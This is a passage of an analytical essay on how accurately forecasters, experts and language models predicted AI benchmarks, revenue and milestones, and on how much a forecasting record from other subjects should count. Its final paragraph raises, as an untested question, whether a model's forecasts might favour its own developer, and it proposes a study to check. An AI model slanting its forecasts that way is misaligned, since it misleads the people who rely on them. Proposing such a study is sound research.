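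Some of the tournament's questions were only loosely related to AI progress. The computing questions included some about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had none of the graphics chips used to train AI models. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth. The benchmark questions are the most relevant, and on those the crowd predicted slower progress than occurred.

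The forecasts were also less informative than usual. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus's numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly scores zero. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on an earlier set of AI questions, but that set had only 11 numerical questions, too few to show whether better forecasters or easier questions explain the higher score.

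When the crowd overestimated, the true value fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, values between the 10th and 50th would be four times as common as values below the 10th. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that forecasts made two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely predicted benchmark results well a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

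| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software fixes (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

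(During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the starting score to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-Bench Verified.)

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that even with a current one, the usual assumption that revenue would double or triple would have given at most $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

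Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters, came 14th out of 421. His result suggests a good general record can carry over to AI questions, but one person's rank on a dozen or so questions is weak evidence.

People with short timelines to human-level AI expected higher benchmark scores than people with longer timelines, but were about as accurate. So even within AI, accuracy over one year was little help in judging whose long-range view was right.

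Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. This was a median forecast, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. By March the best model's task length had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But in November the evaluator METR, where Cotra now works, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, so the January range may turn out to be right.

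### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly forecasts from over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions remain open, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and panel member, compared the forecasts with events. These figures come from his article *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), except for the exact task lengths, which come from the panel's report.

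| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
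| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Only 23% of the experts expected AI to solve nearly all the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030. Even the optimists expected slow progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts predicted a score of at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

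Checking forecasts before their target date makes it more likely that forecasters will appear to have underestimated progress. If a score passes a December forecast early, we already know the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until December. This could matter for the revenue question, where the superforecasters' figure was only slightly below the July total. It can't explain the FrontierMath score, which was three times as high as a forecast that was itself higher than most.

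Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When the leaders predicted something within six months, allowing six to 18 months would have worked well, though such a rule is easier to find in hindsight than to choose in advance. Most of the leaders' public statements also don't include probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured.

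The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. The panel's experts had been less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

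Although forecasters underestimated the pace of some AI developments, Todd and most others expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

On average, the panel's members have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters had started lower, and the gap between the two groups narrowed.

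In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters even expect some milestones sooner than experts do. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. For AGI, which the institute defines as outperforming top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, their median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. (Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which each group considers 80% likely.)

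The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, already close to what both groups expected by the end of the year.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. *AI 2027* was still closer than most forecasts. Its revenue figures were too low, though. It forecast that the largest AI company would be making $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

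Bold public predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions and counts only the one about an Olympiad gold medal as a success. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would soon write 90% of code. Because the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, its success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

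A more substantial objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those forecast in *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

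Naam's comparison doesn't change the fact that the superforecasters' forecasts of exact benchmark scores were too low. But it suggests that someone who corrected for those errors by expecting faster progress everywhere could overshoot on practical work. In the 2019 tournament, too, benchmarks rose faster than expected and other indicators more slowly. Revenue is an exception, since it is a real-world measure and even AI enthusiasts' forecasts of it were too low.

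### AI systems as forecasters of AI

Today's leading AI forecasters are about as accurate as top humans on general questions, but nobody seems to have published a separate score for their answers to AI questions. Metaculus's tournaments include AI questions, such as one in *FutureEval Spring Results* on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was). But the bot team's near-draws with the professionals are based on scores across all topics.

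In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict scientific advances. They wrote questions about 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, 1,141 of them in AI. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered without access to news.

When asked whether a particular result would appear by a certain date, the models were right 45% to 53% of the time on events after their training data ended. Always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. The models were also overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16 to 31 points. They were no better than chance in any field, including AI.

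These questions may have been a poor test of forecasting, however. Many of the false statements were real findings with a detail changed, such as whether a drug lengthens the effect of painkillers. GPT-5.4 was right only about half the time even on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. Its failure on later advances may therefore reflect trouble telling true statements from altered ones, rather than an inability to predict the future.

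Good calibration did not carry over between two kinds of question about the same events. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had expected calibration errors of only 3 and 2 points when they chose which of four methods would lead to an advance, but both were badly overconfident about whether an advance would happen at all.

All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years, but every advance in the set had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that each of 100 advances is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. If researchers score only the advances that came in the first two years, the forecaster's median guess of five years will look far too late.

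The same selection affected Metaculus's early questions about when something would happen. Six of the seven that had resolved by 2021 did so earlier than expected. But the crowd had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then, and only four of them did, while its forecasts implied that nearly six or more would.

Wu and colleagues give one example of a question that avoids the selection because they asked it in advance. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% the next month, earlier than any of the models had predicted. The models erred in the same direction as the human forecasters did on benchmarks, though this is a single question.

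The models' dates were more accurate for AI than for most other sciences. On a scale where 1 means the exact month, they scored 0.48 on AI and 0.20 to 0.29 in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine.

Wu and colleagues also compared how well people and GPT-4o predicted 100 AI advances, giving both the same background information. People were right about whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and their predicted dates were more accurate. However, most of the events had already happened. The researchers told people to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered an outcome without realising it. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

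Language models are better at judging which AI system is stronger. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), they correctly identified which of two systems scored higher on a benchmark for 77% to 80% of pairs. They were less accurate on systems released after their training data ended, but still did better than ranking by release date. A simple statistical model that used only features of the systems' names lost about as much accuracy on the newer systems, so those systems are probably harder to rank, and the drop isn't explained only by the language models having memorized facts about older systems. But ranking systems doesn't require predicting how fast the whole field will improve, which human forecasters got wrong.

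### Why were the forecasts wrong?

Difficulty can explain low accuracy on AI questions but not a consistent bias. If AI questions are harder, good forecasters should give less extreme probabilities and wider ranges, and the results should fall above and below their medians about equally often. The even split in Metaculus's 16 early numerical questions fits this pattern, although the forecasters' ranges were too narrow. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament don't fit it, since all were better than forecasters expected. Difficulty also can't explain why superforecasters did worse than experts on the same four questions.

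A single surprise could explain many errors at once. If n outcomes all have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information on bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the four AI results in the 2022 tournament are worth only 1.6. If they all depended on one thing, superforecasters would have been surprised by a single event to which they gave roughly a 10% chance, which happens to calibrated people all the time.

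Reasoning models may have been what surprised forecasters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability. Extending its trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last.

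But a single surprise can't explain all of these errors. The crowd in the 2019 tournament underestimated benchmark scores before reasoning models existed, and the panel's forecasters underestimated them after months of seeing what these models could do. The forecasters got feedback between these rounds but still didn't raise their forecasts enough. The people who forecast 2025 benchmark scores in Epoch AI's survey were mostly close, however, so forecasters who followed the latest results could largely avoid the error.

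Todd attributes part of the error to forecasters misreading how benchmark scores rise. When a model's odds of solving a problem grow at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to almost 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise two points in one year and predicts another two for the next will guess much too low until the score nears its ceiling. Forecasters would repeat this mistake on every new benchmark that starts near zero.

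The remaining explanation is that superforecasters' calibration on other subjects really did fail to carry over to AI. They qualified as superforecasters on questions where the status quo usually held, so a habit of expecting little change would have served them well. The same habit would make them underestimate AI progress and be less wrong than experts on climate technology, as happened in 2022. The habit would then have carried over to AI without the calibration, as with the invented forecasters who gave the same probability in every domain. This would explain the gap between superforecasters and experts better than the other two explanations do. It doesn't explain why the experts also underestimated AI progress, and a few correlated results can't establish it.

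None of this evidence shows whether forecasters who are more accurate than their peers on other subjects are also more accurate on AI. The 2022 tournament covered both, but so few of its AI questions have resolved that noise could hide even a strong correlation between forecasters' accuracy on AI and on other subjects.

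## How much should a record from other subjects count on an AI question?

People who read forecasts about AI have to decide whose to believe, and a good record on other subjects is often all they have to go on. The usual argument for relying on it goes like this:

1. The record reflects skill, not luck or easy questions.
2. The skill is general.
3. AI questions call on that skill.
4. So the forecaster's answer to an AI question deserves extra weight.

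Each of the three premises is partly true, which justifies giving forecasters with good records in other subjects modest extra weight on most AI questions. But the argument only concerns which forecasters are likely to be more accurate than others. It is no reason to think that AI events the best forecaster rates at 10% happen 10% of the time.

### Do the premises hold?

Long tournament records reflect skill, since the same people keep doing well, but other records may not. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that people who forecast sports or weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast new social movements simply because they have more data. A record therefore means little unless it is compared with the score a simple rule would have got on the same questions.

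The evidence that forecasting skill is general comes mostly from questions about world affairs. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that skill can be narrow even within AI. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would start writing notes to themselves and then become agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. Nardo thinks people predicted AI capabilities well by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, which either can't be done for politics or gives the wrong answer.

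Some AI questions do call on general forecasting skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland estimates what share of American ride-hailing trips will be in self-driving cars in 2027. He starts from the late 2024 share of 0.27%, assumes it will double every year, and gets 2.2%. The experts' median was 7.3%. Mayland suspects that they gave less thought to regulation and manufacturing.

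Mayland also forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. He gave this only a 2% chance because he noticed that the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after a solution is published. OpenAI later announced a solution, in September 2026, but the institute can't recognise it before September 2028. His forecast will probably score very well, and it would have done so however badly he had misjudged AI's mathematical ability. Reading the rules carefully improves scores on AI questions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do.

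### Turning a record into a weight

A forecaster's standing is how many standard deviations they are above the average forecaster. The best guess at their standing on AI is

expected standing on AI = r × √reliability × observed standing

where r is the correlation between true skill on the old subjects and true skill on AI. Reliability, the extent to which a score would repeat, covers the premise that the record reflects skill. The correlation covers the other two premises.

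For illustration, suppose r is 0.5, the reliability is 0.7 and the forecaster's record is 2 standard deviations above average. The forecaster's expected standing on AI is then 0.5 × √0.7 × 2 = 0.84 standard deviations above average. The spread around this estimate is √(1 − r² × reliability) = 0.91, almost as wide as the spread of 1 among all forecasters. The table shows how much these results depend on the correlation.

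| Correlation between subjects | Expected standing on AI | Remaining spread | Chance of being above average on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.74 | 96% |

A reliability of 0.7 is reasonable for a long record. In the two seasons that Himmelstein and colleagues analysed, the correlations between the two halves of the record imply reliabilities of about 0.5 and 0.8 for the whole record.

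Nobody has measured the correlation between a forecaster's record on other subjects and their skill on AI questions. A rough comparison comes from the superforecasters who took the Forecasting Proficiency Test, two-thirds of whom scored in the top quarter. If they had been 2.4 standard deviations above average in their tournament, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between tournament record and test score. The illustrative inputs imply 0.42 between record and skill on AI. But the test wasn't about AI, and superforecasters may have stood out more among its other takers than among keen tournament forecasters.

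The correlation may well be lower for calibration alone. Across the eleven language models in Michael and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between calibration error on one subject and calibration error on another averaged about 0.2.

A standing of 0.84 justifies only a little extra weight. Suppose each standard deviation of standing cuts a forecaster's squared error by a fifth when estimating a quantity, such as a benchmark score. This forecaster's squared error would then be about 17% below average. If forecasters' errors were independent, the best weighted average would give this person about 1.2 times the weight of an average forecaster. By comparison, the classical model gave Ines 200 times as much weight as Otto after ten seed questions.

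Combining many forecasts may help more than finding the right forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in its 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. That is slightly more than the expected gain on an AI question from picking someone with an outstanding general record.

### Errors that everyone shares

A ranking of forecasters can't reveal an error they all make. If everyone's probabilities for AI advances are too low by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and the best forecaster's probabilities are too low as well.

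Nor does it help to rank forecasters who agree. Asked about a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, experts gave a median of 20.4% and superforecasters 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. However much more we trust one group than the other, the answer hardly moves. (Mayland said 40%.)

Past outcomes can reveal a shared error. Suppose a group gave each of 40 AI advances a 10% chance, and a quarter of them happened. The group's odds were 1 to 9, but odds of 1 to 3 would have matched the results, so tripling the odds corrects the error. A new forecast of 30%, or 3 to 7, becomes 9 to 7, or about 56%. In the recalibration formula, this correction sets a to ln 3 and b to 1.

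This correction is very uncertain. With 40 independent outcomes, the observed quarter has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Two standard errors either way gives a range of 11% to 39%, so the corrected forecast could be anything from 33% to 71%.

AI outcomes also tend to be correlated, which makes the uncertainty larger. If each pair had a correlation of 0.1, the 40 outcomes would carry about as much information as 8 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 15 points. The group's 10% would then be only one standard error below the observed quarter. A cautious reader might therefore apply half the correction on the log-odds scale, multiplying the odds by √3 instead of 3, which turns 30% into 43%.

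Forecasts of 10% also can't show what kind of error the group is making. The group may underestimate AI progress in general, or its probabilities may simply be too extreme. In the second case, the right correction is to set a to 0 and b to 0.5, which turns 10% into 25% just as well. But the two rules disagree about other forecasts:

| Original forecast | If the group underestimates progress | If its forecasts are too extreme |
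|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 56% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 70% | 88% | 60% |

To choose between them, we need outcomes for events that the group thought likely as well as for events that it thought unlikely.

The correction has to fit the forecasters as well as the questions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, so tripling its authors' odds of fast progress would increase their error. The size of that error depends on how the results are averaged. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged across categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

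Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Over nine months, the superforecasters on the institute's AI panel raised their estimates of AI's impact. Adjusting their new forecasts with a correction fitted to their old ones may correct the same error twice.

### Near-term questions with a measurable answer

Some AI questions are about a benchmark score or a company's revenue at the end of the year. General skill should help most with these, because they resemble tournament questions. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 and described some ordinary mistakes. Some people guessed too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, partly because they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores. Others predicted scores above the maximum on a machine-learning benchmark.

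But these questions resolve quickly, so forecasters soon have a record on AI itself, and even a short one is useful. In the Good Judgment Project, the average correlation between scores on two questions was about 0.04. If the same is true of AI questions, a record on five of them has a reliability of about 0.17. It is then as informative about skill on AI as the general record in the example, which would take about 56 questions. If the correlation between subjects is 0.5, even an infinitely long general record would be only as informative as a record on about eight AI questions.

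A record of five AI questions is still mostly luck, so it makes sense to use it together with the record from other subjects. The five questions also need to be about different things, because if they all depend on whether one new training method works, they are little better than a single question.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panel members who were most accurate on AI benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. This would be useful if their skill carries over from benchmarks to those topics, but Nardo's examples suggest that it may not carry over to AI's political effects.

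### Questions several years out

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from questions that Philip Tetlock began asking in 1988. Forecasters estimated how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 Tetlock repeated the exercise and added questions about whether certain borders would change. The last forecasts became scorable in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report these results across all three time spans:

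| Topic | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| | Others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| | Others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

Specialists did better on nuclear weapons, almost entirely because their forecasts had better resolution, but had no advantage on borders. Calibration error was about the same for everyone on both topics, equivalent to being off by about 5 points. But forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and, at least over five years, underestimated border changes, so a correction fitted to either topic would have made forecasts on the other worse.

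The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. About 65% of all the probabilities were zero, and good calibration is easier when most events are rare.

The subject seems to have mattered more than how far ahead people were forecasting. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the chance that a forecaster rated a change that happened as more likely than one that didn't. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, this was 97% for specialists and 89% for others. For borders, the best figure was 86%, over only five years. The follow-up suggests that the figures are so high partly because the questions were easy. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. AI capabilities have changed quickly,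 so forecasts of them may lose accuracy much sooner.

Older long-range forecasts are of little help. Muehlhauser looked for studies that scored large, varied collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and all the ones he found had serious problems. Most of the forecasts had no probabilities attached, so their calibration can't be measured. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

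The online discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* quotes one encouraging result that Muehlhauser found in unpublished data from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were close to chance at picking the more likely outcome, while superforecasters were clearly better. Superforecasters were also about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. But this measures resolution rather than calibration, and a year is short compared with the time spans of many AI questions people care about. Commenters also say the results depend heavily on which questions the organisers asked.

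On some of the longer-range AI questions, choosing the right group of forecasters would hardly matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. Assuming AGI comes this century, the experts gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a 26-year range that is much wider than the gap between the groups.

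### Questions without precedent

A general record should count least on questions about events that have never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. Tetlock also asked about an event with few precedents, the use of nuclear weapons in combat. These are the average probabilities from 1997:

| Time span | Specialists in nuclear proliferation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
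| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war happened in the first 25 years, so the specialists have scored better so far. But Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists would have scored worse than the others if a war had happened before 2007, so the specialists' better record depends on a single outcome. That record also doesn't help with the longer forecasts, because the two groups agree on them.

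Scores on AI catastrophe will have the same problem. Each year without a catastrophe improves the relative score of whoever gave the lowest probability, but only slightly. Ten such years would favour someone who says 1% a year over someone who says 3% by odds of about 1.2 to 1.

Readers can at least check whether a forecaster's numbers fit together. If the risk is the same every year and each year is independent, a yearly risk of f gives a risk over T years of

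1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century, and a 10% risk over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave at least 10% for five years raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula and were also more accurate on their subject, though forecasts can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. The risk from AI probably isn't constant, so someone who departs from the formula may have a good reason, but they should be able to explain it.

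### What to ask of a record

These questions help to judge a person's record:

- How many questions have resolved, who chose them, and how would a simple rule have scored?
- How many were about AI, and of the same kind as the new question?
- How far ahead were the forecasts?
- When the person gave probabilities close to the one at issue, how often did the events happen?
- Did the person work alone, or with a team or a market price to consult?

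For a language model, it also matters whether the forecasts were live, meaning made before the outcomes were known, since the answers to past questions can leak. But live records cover a narrow range of questions. Metaculus's examples of typical questions from its spring 2026 tournament are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The second is about an AI company, but a model could answer it well and still be poor at predicting AI progress.

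The record may also belong to a different system from the one giving the answer. According to Alexander, the AI forecasters that match top humans are usually specialised systems built by start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A specialised system's score therefore isn't a reliable guide to how well a chatbot will answer a question about AI.

Finally, the forecaster may have an interest in the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters on when AI would beat their own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the institute's summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). A separate problem is that some forecasters will also judge the institute's AGI question, which depends on whether most of the panel's members agree that AGI exists.

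A forecaster's stake in the outcome isn't enough reason to dismiss their forecast. Proliferation specialists overestimated the danger of proliferation less than the others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate it because it made their work important. The leaders of AI companies benefit from excitement about AI, yet Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, while superforecasters were much too cautious. Mayland considered whether Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was prone to exaggeration before giving a lot of weight to his statement that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. When someone with a stake has made earlier predictions, the size of their past errors is a better guide than their motive.

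A model's developer may also benefit from forecasts of fast AI progress or of its own success, and it controls the model's training. No published study appears to have tested whether models' forecasts favour their developers. Researchers could start by having models from several companies forecast each of these companies' benchmark scores and revenues, then check whether each model overestimates its own developer's results more than the other models do.
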